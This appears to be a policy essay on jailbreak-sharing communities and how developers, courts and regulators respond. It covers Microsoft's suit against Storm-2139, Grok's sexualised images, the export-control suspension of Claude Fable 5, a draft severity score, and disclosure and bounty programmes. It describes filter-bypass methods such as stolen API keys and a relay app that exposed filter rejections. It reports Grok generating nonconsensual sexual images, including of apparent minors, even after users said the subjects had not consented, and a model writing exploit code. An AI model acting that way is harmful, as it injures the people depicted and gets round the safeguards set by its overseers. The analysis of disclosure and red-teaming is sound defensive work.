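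Inconvenience seems to deter people in much the same way everywhere. Many people who used a hate forum or a booter weren't committed enough to look for its new address, and someone who wants one picture of a classmate may not be either. Repeated bans or seizures look less promising. The second round of booter seizures achieved almost nothing, perhaps because the less committed operators had already quit and the others had learned to reopen faster.

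A copied prompt is harder to suppress than a forum or a booter. A hate forum needs members who keep coming back, and a booter needs somebody to run its servers, but a prompt saved in a text file needs no upkeep. But a prompt is useful only while it still works on the model. After an update like OpenAI's of November 2023, which defeated most attempts with old jailbreaks, people need a new technique, and a busy forum is the easiest place to find one. A ban should therefore do the most good just after a fix, when old prompts have stopped working and a ban makes new ones harder to find. Adapters don't stop working after an update, so a host has to act before people download them.

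Bans also take away a place that developers can watch. OpenAI's staff and journalists could read r/ChatGPTJailbreak openly, which they can't do with an invitation-only Discord server. The same problem limits research on migration. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues chose their two communities partly because both had moved to public websites, and they note that scattered private channels would have been much harder to study. Former members of r/ChatGPTJailbreak appear to have scattered in roughly that way, so the best evidence on migration comes from groups that moved differently.

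Sellers are easier to track than hobbyists. Booter operators needed customers to find them, so their Telegram channels were generally public, and Vu and colleagues could collect more than 34,000 messages from 52 of them. The Discord channels were harder to track because they were unstable and Discord often banned them quickly. Operators of nudification bots also need to advertise, but people who trade jailbreaks for fun can move out of sight to a private server without losing anything.

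Reddit can also quarantine a subreddit, a milder measure than a ban that might keep the community in view. The forum disappears from search results and the front page, and visitors see a warning before they enter. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, reviewing earlier research in their study of influencers, report that quarantines reduced activity, especially the arrival of newcomers, without a lasting fall in racism or misogyny among those who stayed. Although that is a poor result for a hate forum, it could be a decent one for a jailbreak forum, because newcomers are the people most likely to need a prompt they can copy, and the developer could keep reading. Reddit would still have to delete requests for fake nudes of particular people, because a warning page does not protect the people targeted.

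The r/ChatGPTJailbreak ban could still provide better evidence. If members really had no warning, they had little chance to set up a replacement site, as r/The_Donald's moderators had done months ahead. OpenAI could count the accounts trying techniques posted only on that subreddit in the weeks before and after the ban, then compare the change with that for techniques that stayed online elsewhere. A fall like the one after HackForums closed its booter section would be a good reason to ask hosts for more bans. If there was no fall, the ban only deprived OpenAI of a free source of jailbreak reports.

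## Cases in which someone was held to account

In three public cases since 2024, someone was held to account for the misuse of an AI model or for a gap in its safeguards. Microsoft sued people who sold or used stolen access to its image generator. Regulators and victims took action against the companies behind Grok. The US government restricted two of Anthropic's models because of a jailbreak that Amazon researchers had found and no user community had spread.

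Cases like these become public because the abuse was conspicuous or because a court or government stepped in. A developer that blocks a technique the day someone posts it leaves no public record, so we can't infer from these three cases how developers usually behave. They do show that certain responses are possible and roughly how quickly each one worked. None of the cases had a comparison group, so what would have happened otherwise is a matter of judgement.

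### The suit against Storm-2139

In January 2024, sexually explicit AI images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X, where people viewed them tens of millions of times. The news site 404 Media traced them to a Telegram group whose members swapped prompts for Designer, a free Microsoft image tool that anyone could use. Microsoft tightened the tool's safeguards, and X blocked searches for Swift's name for a few days.

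Microsoft went to court over a different group, which did rely on theft. In late July 2024 it noticed someone making forbidden images with its customers' API keys, according to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025). An API key is a long random string that a customer's software sends with each request to prove it may use a service. These keys belonged to several American companies and gave access to the Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft sells OpenAI's models to businesses. The group allegedly used them to make thousands of harmful images with OpenAI's image model, DALL·E.

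Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia in December 2024. By February 2025 it could name four of them, who appeared to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. In Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*, the company calls the network Storm-2139 and divides its members into three groups:

- Creators wrote the software.
- Providers adapted it and supplied it to customers, often at several levels of service and price.
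- Users made the pictures, many of them sexual images of celebrities.

The software had two main parts, an app and a relay. The app had a simple form for describing a picture, so that people who couldn't program could use the stolen keys. It also showed users when Microsoft's filter had rejected a request, which helped them work out what the filter would allow. The relay sent each request to Microsoft with a stolen key and returned the picture. Providers also gave customers detailed instructions for making forbidden images.

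Storm-2139 therefore combined stolen access with the sharing of misuse techniques, and Microsoft's choice of defendants helps to separate the two. Three of the unnamed defendants had used the stolen access but did not appear to have made anything that broke Microsoft's rules. By suing them, Microsoft treated the theft as enough to justify a lawsuit, even without misuse of the model.

Most of Microsoft's seven claims would probably fail in the opposite case, where a customer pays for an account and posts a prompt that gets past the filter. The last column of this table is an interpretation of the claims, not a court's ruling.

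| Claim | What Microsoft alleges | Would it cover a paying customer who posts a jailbreak? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Entering Microsoft's computers without authorisation, using stolen keys | Probably not, because the customer is allowed in |
| Digital Millennium Copyright Act, circumvention | Getting round the key system and the content filters | Possibly, for the filters |
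| Digital Millennium Copyright Act, trafficking | Supplying tools and services designed mainly for that purpose | Possibly, if a prompt counts as such a tool |
| Lanham Act, on trademarks | Spreading images whose hidden data name Microsoft as the source | Not for posting the prompt alone |
| Racketeering law | Running a continuing enterprise through wire fraud and the misuse of stolen credentials | No |
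| Trespass to chattels, under Virginia law | Using and burdening Microsoft's computers without permission | Probably not |
| Interference with contracts, under Virginia law | Draining the accounts of Microsoft's customers | No |

The copyright claims matter most to people who share techniques. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to a copyrighted work. Microsoft argues that its software, including the filters, is a creative work, and that the defendants accessed parts of it that the filters would otherwise have blocked. If a court accepted this argument, it could apply to people who jailbreak a model through their own accounts, and to anyone who distributes tools for doing so. The argument seems strained, since a jailbreaker wants a forbidden picture, not access to Microsoft's code. A court could also rule for Microsoft on the same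 claim without deciding this point, because the stolen keys are a simpler ground.

Under each copyright claim, Microsoft could choose fixed damages of $200 to $2,500 per violation instead of proving its losses. It alleges at least 2,500 violations. Damages for that number would be between $500,000 and $6.25 million, which is moderate for a company of its size.

### What the suit achieved

Early in the case, the court authorised Microsoft to seize a website that the company considered essential to the scheme. The filings became public in January 2025, according to Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024). Members of the network soon began speculating about which of them Microsoft had sued, and published personal details of the company's lawyers. Several suspected members emailed the lawyers to blame somebody else. One sender, who may have had reasons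 to exaggerate, claimed that a single relay had more than 3,500 users.

Microsoft treats this reaction as evidence that the suit deterred people. The suit certainly alarmed them, but Microsoft gives no count of forbidden images before and after the seizure. The booter seizures are a reason not to read too much into a website's disappearance, because attacks recovered even where the returning sites had lost most of their visitors.

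Microsoft may have done more against the group by cancelling and replacing the stolen keys than by suing. It says in its complaint that this stopped the group from using them after September 2024, three months before it sued. Only Microsoft, as the issuer of the keys, could cancel them, and it needed neither a judge nor the members' names. But the lawsuit also took down the website and identified people who might otherwise have come back with new keys, which cancelling the keys could not do.

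Microsoft said in 2025 that it was preparing to refer members of Storm-2139 to prosecutors in the United States and abroad. It also dropped its civil claims against a suspected member in Illinois to avoid complicating a possible criminal case. *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, Microsoft's list of its operations up to June 2026, records arrests in one other case and prison sentences in another, but for Storm-2139 it records only the seizure of web domains.

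The companies whose keys the group stole lost money from their accounts, and Microsoft spent months investigating. Microsoft asked the court to award it damages and the defendants' profits, so even a complete victory would not compensate the celebrities whose likenesses the group used in the pictures. A developer's lawsuit can punish members of a community, but it protects victims only indirectly, by making further abuse harder.

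### Grok's images on X

At the end of 2025, people could get similar pictures without stolen keys or much skill. Users of X asked Grok to edit photographs of women, and sometimes children, to show them in bikinis or otherwise undressed, and Grok posted the results publicly. Meanwhile, members of the Telegram group that Maiberg followed were sharing ways to get around the safeguards of Grok and other image generators.

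The research group AI Forensics collected about 20,000 images that Grok made on X between 25 December and 1 January. About half showed people, mostly women, in minimal clothing, according to the group's *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026). The sample doesn't show how many such images Grok made in that period or how many of the people had agreed to the edit. Some users presumably asked for pictures of themselves or of imaginary people.

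Elon Musk had joined in himself, as Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) recounts, so nobody at xAI needed to read Telegram to learn about this. After someone used Grok to put a bikini on a well-known picture of the actor Ben Affleck, Musk asked Grok to replace Affleck's head with Musk's own, and replied "perfect" to the result. Musk was editing an image of himself, which wrongs nobody, but Mike Masnick, who wrote the article, argues that it drew a great deal of attention to what Grok would do. Once the press had reported that users were doing the same to children, Musk warned that those users would "suffer consequences".

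A company head who jokes along with a trend is closer to encouraging misuse than a moderator who overlooks a post. The joke alone wouldn't prove that xAI wanted people to undress strangers, which is roughly what a court would need to find under the *Cox* majority's test for copyright cases. But the joke does make it hard for the company to argue that it didn't know.

X then introduced measures to stop users editing pictures of people into explicit images, as described in CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*. By 13–14 January, the share of Grok's images on X that showed people in minimal clothing had fallen from about half to below 10%.

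This is the clearest before-and-after result in the three cases, and it took about two weeks. Some of the fall might have happened anyway, because a craze that starts over the holidays can fade when they end. Press coverage and the threat of an investigation may also have scared off some users. The figure is a share, so the number of such pictures could have fallen by more or less than that, depending on how many images Grok was making in total. Even so, a drop of four-fifths or more so quickly is hard to explain by users losing interest. The fix didn't require closing the Telegram group or identifying its members.

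The fix did not cover every way of reaching Grok. AI Forensics, working with WIRED, found that people could make far more explicit images on Grok's own website and app than on X, including full nudity and sexual acts. On 19 January it was still finding sexualised media that seemed to show minors, which it reported to French regulators and to a French organisation officially recognised for flagging illegal content. Limiting Grok on X, where misuse had been most visible, dealt with the public embarrassment first, but someone who wanted a private picture of a classmate could still go to the website.

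The shared tips probably mattered least on X in December, when a plain request was enough, and more where safeguards blocked such requests. Better safeguards make these techniques more valuable, so a developer that fixes its model should expect more interest in groups that share them, at least from the most determined users.

### Regulators and courts after Grok

Ofcom, the British regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January 2026. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the investigation concerned the company's duties to assess the risk of illegal content, protect users from that content and protect children. Three days later Ofcom called X's new measures a "welcome development" but kept the case open. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces British privacy law, started its own investigation.

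After nine months, Ofcom had still not ruled. On 14 October it narrowed the case to illegal content and X's handling of reports and complaints, according to Digital Policy Alert. By then, X had changed its systems to block pornography for children and for users who hadn't verified their age. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that Ofcom had begun deciding whether X broke the law. If Ofcom thinks it did, it must issue a provisional decision and let X respond before making a final one.

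The News International also relays a Reuters report that Grok was still making sexualised images on request, even when users told it that the people shown had not consented. This failure is more serious than one caused by a clever jailbreak, because the user has plainly said that the request is abusive. It also qualifies the January result, since a large fall in the images Grok posted publicly is compatible with a safeguard that still fails when tested directly.

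The victims' lawsuits have moved slowly as well. A group of women is suing xAI in California over sexual deepfakes and wants to represent others in the same position. In July 2026 a judge let them keep their names secret, finding their fears of harm and retaliation reasonable, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*. In late September the company, since renamed SpaceXSI, failed to get the case paused or moved to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. Neither ruling decides whether the company is liable or whether Section 230 protects it.

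A separate proposed class action, filed in August, makes the more serious allegation that xAI knowingly lets Grok make nonconsensual sexual images, including images of children, and then uses them to train the model, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*. If the plaintiff can prove this, it becomes much harder to argue that only users are to blame, because xAI would have used their abuse of Grok to improve it for later users.

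xAI has also failed so far to stop Minnesota's nudification law, which lets officials fine technology companies. MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) reports that in September a federal judge declined to suspend the law while xAI's challenge continues. This law and the EU's nudification ban are probably the most lasting changes since the scandal, and both apply even to companies that never had a user community.

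### xAI's suit against a user

In July 2026, xAI sued one of its users in Texas. It alleges that he made child sexual abuse images with Grok, and it wants him to cover what his victims' lawsuits cost the company. xAI bases its claim on an indemnification clause in its terms of service, in which users promise to pay for legal trouble they cause.

In principle, such a clause needn't hurt victims. If they won against xAI, the company would pay them and then try to recover the money from the user, who might not have any. The danger is that xAI's complaint, which Techdirt quotes, presents the problem as bad people breaking a clear rule. That is true of the user, but it doesn't explain why Grok carried out the requests.

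The complaint also includes enforcement figures of a kind that developers seldom publish. By that point in 2026, xAI had suspended 52,222 accounts and made 73,604 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearinghouse for such reports. xAI credits these reports with at least 244 arrests, or about one for every 300 reports. The ratio will probably improve because investigations take time, but many of the accounts may belong to people American police can't reach.

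These totals are a good sign that xAI acts against individual users, but they don't measure how well it does so. In one of the victims' suits, a woman in Wyoming alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make more than 7,000 abuse images from a photograph taken when she was 11. According to her suit, xAI reported him but sent only the original, innocent photograph as evidence, then didn't answer when police asked for the generated images and the internet address that would have helped identify him. If that is right, a report that counts towards xAI's total was of little use to investigators.

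Her suit also alleges that he chose Grok because it was less restrictive than other models. It doesn't mention a forum or a jailbreak, so even perfect moderation of user communities would not have stopped him from using the model.

By autumn 2026, Grok's failures had done the most harm to the people in the pictures. Some users had lost their accounts, and some faced prosecution. The company had paid for lawyers, but no regulator or court in these proceedings had yet made it pay a fine or damages. Ofcom's investigation, the women's suit and xAI's own claim did not target the people who traded tips on Telegram.

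### The suspension of Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defending computer systems. Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards and went on general release.

On 12 June the US government placed both models under export controls, which required Anthropic to keep them from foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everybody. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government issued the order because researchers at Amazon had found a prompting method that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote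 code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Anthropic's post doesn't give the government's reasoning, but the facts in it support a serious case for the order. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and nearly all human experts. Fable 5 is the same model with safeguards. When someone gets past those safeguards within days of release, officials can't tell at first whether the method gives access to a little of that ability or most of it. If it's most, attackers could do irreversible damage, whereas a suspended model can return in a few weeks. If the government relied on the developer's assessment of the problem, it would be trusting the company with the most to lose from a suspension.

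Anthropic argues that the technique gave attackers nothing new. It tested other models and found that several less capable ones, including a competitor's, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic also argues that the bypass was minor. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers check requests and answers for dangerous hacking. Anthropic sets them to block many requests that are probably harmless, so a technique has to get through this "safety margin" before it reaches anything harmful. Anthropic says Amazon's technique got into the margin but no further. It adds that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the US Department of Commerce, agreed that the safeguards were extremely strong.

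Both arguments can be right, because the government acted before this testing and Anthropic is describing its results. They conflict over what should happen until such testing is done. The restrictions lasted 18 days. Checking whether older models could produce the same code probably didn't require that long, though persuading officials that no worse version of the technique existed would take longer. A shorter suspension, or one that covered only hacking requests, might have achieved the same safety with much less disruption. But export controls restrict who may receive a product, so they are poorly suited to that kind of compromise.

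The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding, and the system passes those to an older model. So customers who had nothing to do with the jailbreak lost the model for almost three weeks, and the version they got back was slightly more restrictive. Anthropic also promised to tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and to share its new safeguards for independent testing.

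The Amazon technique seems to have done less harm than Grok, but it drew a faster and harsher response. By Anthropic's account, the technique exposed only routine defensive work, yet the company lost its best product for 18 days. Grok publicly generated undressed images of real people, and X was still waiting for a ruling nine months later. This is partly because governments fear a cyberattack on a power grid more than the humiliation of many individuals. The legal tools also differ. An export order can take effect the same day, while Ofcom must gather evidence and hear the company's reply before it decides.

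The case also shows that a developer can face severe consequences for a jailbreak that never appeared on a forum, so moderating communities would not have protected Anthropic.

### Scoring a jailbreak's severity

Anthropic thinks part of the problem was that companies and governments had no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is. It distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which only reach into the safety margin, from narrow harmful ones, which unlock one dangerous behaviour. The worst are universal jailbreaks, which unlock a whole class of dangerous behaviours. When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back, it said that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for that model.

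With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic has started to draft a common severity score. The June 2026 proposal has four parts:

1. Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools, including weaker AI models, can already do.
2. Breadth: how many different offensive tasks the same technique works for.
3. Ease of weaponization: how little effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack. A prompt that works on the first or second try scores high.
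4. Discoverability: how easily somebody can get hold of the technique. One that is already widely known online scores high.

Anthropic described the proposal as a work in progress and expected it to change. The proposal has no numerical scale, so the following example uses an invented scale, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), and an invented technique. The technique gets a model to write working attack code for one kind of flaw in web software, usually by the second try. At first, only the researcher who discovered the technique knows about it. Then somebody posts it to a forum with 200,000 members.

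| Part of the score | Before posting | After posting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gain | 3 | 3 |
| Breadth | 1 | 1 |
| Ease of weaponization | 4 | 4 |
| Discoverability | 1 | 5 |
| Total if the parts are added | 9 | 13 |
| Total if the parts are multiplied | 12 | 60 |

Posting the technique directly changes only its discoverability, because the model and the prompt stay the same. This raises the severity by less than half if its components are added, but fivefold if they are multiplied. Multiplying seems closer to the truth for techniques that any reader can use, since the expected harm depends on both how many people have the technique and what each can do with it. Adding may suit a technique that only a few experts could use, because most of the forum's members would get nothing from it.

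A forum can also raise the other parts of the score indirectly. Members may shorten the prompt until it works the first time, or adapt it to other kinds of flaw. If ease rose to 5 and breadth to 3, the multiplied score would be 225. This is plausible because Shen and colleagues found that small changes in wording greatly improved the success rate of some old jailbreaks.

A fix can lower the scores. Suppose the developer blocks the posted prompt before anyone improves it, so that an attacker needs many skilled attempts to get anything and ease falls from 4 to 1. The added score drops from 13 to 10, and the multiplied score from 60 to 15. Both are close to their values when only one person knew the technique. The developer can do this without getting the post deleted, although the scores would rise again if readers found a rewording that worked.

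The framework suits attacks on computer systems much better than the abuse of individuals. A nudification prompt would get a low score for capability gain because Telegram bots already offer the same thing. The score makes sense for deciding whether a threat to a power grid needs an emergency response. But a developer that used it to sort every report would keep handling nudification reports last, however many of these prompts users posted, and the people in the photographs would have to wait.

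Developers would also be scoring jailbreaks of their own models, and a company that expects a suspension if a jailbreak scores high has a reason to score it low. The score will be more credible if an outside tester can repeat the assessment. Anthropic's comparison with other models is a good start, because anyone with the report and access to those models could check it.

Discoverability is the only part that nobody can score by testing the model. Anthropic has promised round-the-clock monitoring of the main channels through which people submit jailbreaks and has opened a reporting programme for security researchers, but these cover only techniques that somebody chose to report. To find out whether a technique is already circulating, a developer has to look at the forums and marketplaces where people share such techniques.

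## What it costs security research

Rules against sharing misuse techniques also affect people who look for flaws so that developers can fix them. Interviews suggest that these testers learn much of their craft from public posts, including some that developers might want to remove. There is much less evidence on how many testers stop testing because of the rules.

### How testers learn from each other

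For *Summon a demon and bind it*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2025) interviewed 28 people who attack language models for fun or for work. They held the interviews in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT came out. The team started with the people who posted most about the subject and asked each to suggest others. Participants included staff at Microsoft and Google, professors, an artist and someone who handled inventory at a cannabis farm.

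The team used grounded theory, a method that builds an explanation from what interviewees say instead of testing a hypothesis chosen beforehand. They labelled more than 2,000 passages in about 27 hours of recordings, then grouped the labels into categories. The method is good for mapping the range of things people do but not for counting them, so the paper mostly replaces numbers with words such as "most" (more than 14 participants) and "many" (7 to 13).

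Most participants attacked models for fun, usually in their own time. Curiosity was another common motive, and one person described spending an hour or two on a question that began as a whim. Many also worried about what would happen if nobody tested the models openly. Others wanted a job in the field or enjoyed the online attention a funny result got.

None of the participants in Inie and colleagues' study said they wanted to do harm. This is weak evidence about jailbreakers in general, because the researchers chose people who shared their work openly and included harmless intent in their definition of the activity. They also acknowledge that participants were unlikely to confess to crimes. The study describes testers whom developers should want to keep, but it can't show what share of a jailbreak forum's members are like them.

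The testers depended heavily on each other for ideas, which they traded on Twitter, Reddit, Discord and Slack. One compared the process to improvised comedy, in which people keep reworking the same idea. Even professionals relied on the amateurs. One participant's company red team began with an academic framework for attacking AI systems, but for its next targets it started from scratch and did what Twitter users had been doing for months. If developers got every such post removed, their own testers would lose a source of ideas.

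This kind of research is easy to disrupt. Most of the amateurs spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attack, so applying for written permission could easily take longer than the test. Few participants kept organised records, and much of what the community knew was in screenshots scattered around the internet, so a moderator who deletes a post may be deleting the only copy.

By the time Inie and colleagues published their paper, many of the techniques in it had stopped working on the most popular models. They partly credit the community's openness, which they say made it easier for developers to find and fix vulnerabilities. That is plausible, but they did not measure it, and developers don't always act on public information. In an article on research at Ben-Gurion University, Futurism reported that a jailbreak technique known for more than seven months still worked on many leading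 chatbots.

### Reported fear and measured deterrence

The main proposal for protecting testers is *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues. They ask developers to promise voluntarily not to sue researchers or close their accounts for good-faith research in the public interest, as long as the researchers follow established practice for disclosing flaws. More than 350 people signed an open letter in support.

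The most important condition is who decides what counts as good faith. At the time, Meta and Anthropic left that decision to their own "sole discretion". A tester who has embarrassed a company has little reason to trust a promise that the company can withdraw by calling the work malicious. Longpre and colleagues suggest that a university or another independent body could decide which researchers get protected accounts.

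The signatures show that many people in the field support the idea, but not how much research the rules have prevented. One way to estimate that would be to count independent tests of a company's models before and after it adopted a safe harbour, and compare the change with the change at companies that didn't adopt one. There seems to be no such study yet, so the evidence consists of individual cases and of what researchers say they fear.

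Developers have responded differently to people who document flaws in their products. In January 2024 the artist Reid Southen and the scientist Gary Marcus wrote in IEEE Spectrum that the image generator Midjourney had produced near-copies of film stills. Midjourney had banned Southen after he reported his first results, and again when he opened a new account, but the bans did not stop the article. In *Cross-Model Context Inheritance in Anthropic's Claude*, a researcher documenting a flaw describes repeatedly getting Claude to produce content that Anthropic's policies prohibit. Anthropic never restricted the researcher's account. Since developers publish little about whom they suspend, outsiders can't tell which experience is more typical.

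The most useful survey of researchers' fear of legal action is old and concerns ordinary software. In 2016, a working group convened by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, asked security researchers about reporting flaws. Sixty per cent said the threat of legal action might keep them from working with a vendor, but 92% generally gave vendors a chance to fix flaws before publishing. The survey probably underestimates deterrence, because people who had already given up security research were unlikely to answer it. The interviews with testers have the same weakness.

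### The legal threats

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against computer misuse, probably doesn't apply to a tester who uses a paid account and ordinary prompts, because the company gave them access. Justice Department policy since 2022 has been not to charge people for good-faith security research. But the policy covers work on security flaws, and it isn't obvious that racial bias in a chatbot, or an image model that undresses people, counts as a security flaw. The policy also doesn't stop a company from suing. Most testers probably have little risk of losing such a case, but a student may be unable to pay a lawyer to fight it.

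Copyright law also threatens security research, because the argument Microsoft made against Storm-2139 could make it illegal to bypass a developer's content filters. The US Copyright Office considers exemptions from the relevant rule every three years. Researchers asked for one to cover testing generative AI for bias and other harmful output, but the office refused in October 2024. It reasoned that the obstacles they described came mostly from companies' control over their own services, for instance through account bans, and that an exemption would not remove them.

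If the office was right, developers could solve most of the problem themselves by changing their terms. But four months after the refusal, Microsoft's amended complaint included the argument about content filters. Nothing suggests that Microsoft would sue an academic, but a company that wanted to could use the same argument.

### Bounties and vetted access

Many developers now run programmes for testers, which differ in whom they admit, what those people may publish and how quickly the company replies.

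OpenAI's 2025 bounty for biology jailbreaks of GPT-5 was among the most restrictive. It offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten test questions. OpenAI invited participants or selected them from applications, and required them to sign a confidentiality agreement covering their prompts and findings. This secrecy is easy to defend when the findings could include a method for getting help with biological weapons. But it also means that the public learns only what OpenAI decides to reveal, and that testers can't threaten to publish if a fix is slow.

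The programme that Anthropic launched on the reporting platform HackerOne in June 2026 is less exclusive but narrow. Security researchers can use it to report possible hacking jailbreaks for Fable 5, but not a nudification prompt for another company's image editor or a jailbreak that gets Fable 5 to explain how to make a nerve agent. The announcement sets no deadline for replies and no rule on publication. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using against a power grid, Anthropic promises to start deploying temporary protections as soon as it confirms the severity. It has also asked for criticism of its draft severity score, so testers can at least see how the company might judge their reports.

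Under vetted access, a developer lets selected outsiders test a model, sometimes before release. CNAS (2026), a US think tank, describes how developers worked with government testers such as the UK AI Security Institute. By January 2026, testers had spent more than 1,700 hours and made 198,000 attempts against an Anthropic defence without finding a universal jailbreak, though they had found narrower ones. The next month, the institute developed a new method for attacking closed models. Vetted testers can therefore find serious problems even after a large test has gone well. The EU's code of practice gives similar outsiders some protection and normally limits how long a developer can delay their findings.

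Vetted access can exclude skilled people because developers tend to choose institutions and people with credentials. In Inie and colleagues' sample, the professors might qualify, but the inventory worker at a cannabis farm almost certainly wouldn't, regardless of their skill at breaking models.

Mozilla's programme 0DIN is an independent alternative. It pays outsiders for jailbreaks and passes them to the developers. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports how many jailbreaks that 0DIN already knew about worked on three successive Claude models:

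| Model | Known jailbreaks that worked |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 130 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91 |
| Claude Fable 5 | at least 11 |

This is encouraging evidence that a model can get much harder to break without anyone publishing the techniques. It doesn't show that 0DIN's reports caused the improvement, since Fable 5 also had much stricter filters than earlier models. The last figure is a minimum because Fable 5's suspension cut the testing short. Even so, 11 old jailbreaks still worked on the first day, so a developer with a private archive of techniques may not have blocked them all.

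### Reports without answers

A reporting channel is of little use if nobody replies. *Cross-Model Context Inheritance in Anthropic's Claude* describes how a researcher tried four of Anthropic's reporting channels in the first week. Anthropic had promised an answer within three business days but replied about four business days late. It classified the report as "feedback and thoughtful suggestions" in one response and said in another that it had forwarded the report to a security team. The researcher never got a reply from the address to which Anthropic's automated system directs reports about model safety. After 94 days, the researcher still had no substantive answer, and Anthropic had released a new model.

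A second complaint appeared on 5 December 2026 in *Anthropic* (2026), an article on the Greek technology site iGuRu.gr. A security researcher had found seven ways to jailbreak language models, working with people from CERT, a security group at Carnegie Mellon University. Two of the seven worked on Claude. He reported these to Anthropic, which marked them "resolved". Shortly before the company's stock market listing in November, he tried one again and found that the same prompts still worked. He says Anthropic did not answer his reports about it. AInauten's *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side*, which summarises the IEEE Spectrum article that the Greek site links to, names him as Dave Kuszmar.

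The technique in the December complaint may have been public since April 2025. That month CERT/CC, the part of the Carnegie Mellon group that coordinates reports of flaws, published a note on two jailbreaks. Each worked with almost the same wording on models from several companies, including Claude and ChatGPT. One has the same name as the technique in the complaint. If it is the same technique, Claude was still vulnerable about a year and a half after a public warning.

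Anthropic had made no known public reply by 5 December, and there may be an innocent explanation. The company could have fixed the flaw in the model it was then offering, and the flaw could have returned in a newer one. It could also have decided that the answers weren't dangerous, as it did after another researcher publicly claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 in June. Kovacs, an editor at SecurityWeek, reported that Anthropic examined that researcher's examples and concluded that some had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public.

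Either explanation would be a decent defence, but a company has to give it to the person who made the report. In the 2016 survey, researchers who had bypassed private reporting mostly did so because their expectations weren't met, especially about communication. Seventy per cent expected regular updates, while only 15% expected payment. A developer that wants fewer public jailbreaks might therefore do better to hire people to answer email than to raise its bounties.

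Two complaints don't show that Anthropic is worse at handling reports than its competitors. People rarely write articles about a quick, helpful reply, and a company that invites reports will disappoint more people than one that never asks for them. Developers could settle the matter by publishing how many reports they receive and how long they typically take to reply and to fix the problem.

### An illustration of filtering posts

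Moderation can also remove research by mistake. To use invented numbers, suppose an official forum receives 10,000 posts about safeguards, 200 of which contain a harmful technique. If the developer installs a filter that catches 95% of the harmful posts and wrongly flags 5% of the others, it will flag 190 harmful posts and 490 harmless ones.

| | Harmful posts | Legitimate posts | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
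| Posted | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |
| Removed | 190 | 490 | 680 |
| Left up | 10 | 9,310 | 9,320 |

Of the filter's 680 removals, 490 (72%) are mistakes, even though the filter sounds accurate. Legitimate posts outnumber harmful ones by 49 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces many mistaken removals.

The 72% can also mislead. An ordinary member's legitimate post has only a one in 20 chance of being removed, which may be tolerable if the harmful posts are bad enough. But the mistakes would not be spread evenly. A complaint that the chatbot refused to discuss a novel looks nothing like a jailbreak, whereas a researcher's analysis of why a jailbreak works may quote half of it. Most of the 490 posts removed by mistake would probably be analyses like this, so researchers would lose far more than 5% of their legitimate posts.

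Human review prevents many wrongful removals. If moderators read the 680 flagged posts and judge nine out of ten correctly, they remove 171 harmful posts and 49 legitimate ones. Mistakes fall to 22% of removals, but 29 harmful posts stay up instead of 10. A company the size of OpenAI or Google can easily afford to have people review 680 of the 10,000 posts.

The share of removals that are mistakes also depends on how much of a site's content is harmful. If half of a marketplace's 10,000 listings were harmful, the original filter would remove 4,750 harmful listings and 250 legitimate ones, so only 5% of removals would be mistakes. Automatic removal is therefore much easier to justify on a site that mostly sells nudification prompts than on a general help forum.

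### Private reporting as a substitute

A developer could reply that research doesn't need public posts. If a tester sends a technique privately, the company gets everything it needs to fix the model, and nobody else can copy the wording. The tester can still publish later. Many software researchers settled on this compromise, called coordinated disclosure, after a long dispute over publishing flaws.

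The public gains very little from the exact wording of a working jailbreak prompt, and some well-known jailbreakers seem willing to hold back. In July 2026 Pliny the Liberator, who built a reputation on posting jailbreaks openly, withheld a technique. Withholding a technique prevents people from copying it, but someone else can still find the flaw unless the developer also learns about it and fixes it.

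Private reporting works badly when the developer doesn't respond. The tester then needs a way to apply pressure, and a permanent confidentiality agreement takes that away. Reporting to CERT/CC doesn't depend on the developer's goodwill, because CERT/CC normally publishes 45 days after it receives a report, whether or not there is a fix. CERT/CC can describe the type of flaw and the affected models without printing a prompt people could copy. It can also warn several companies at once, which matters when the same wording works on all their models.

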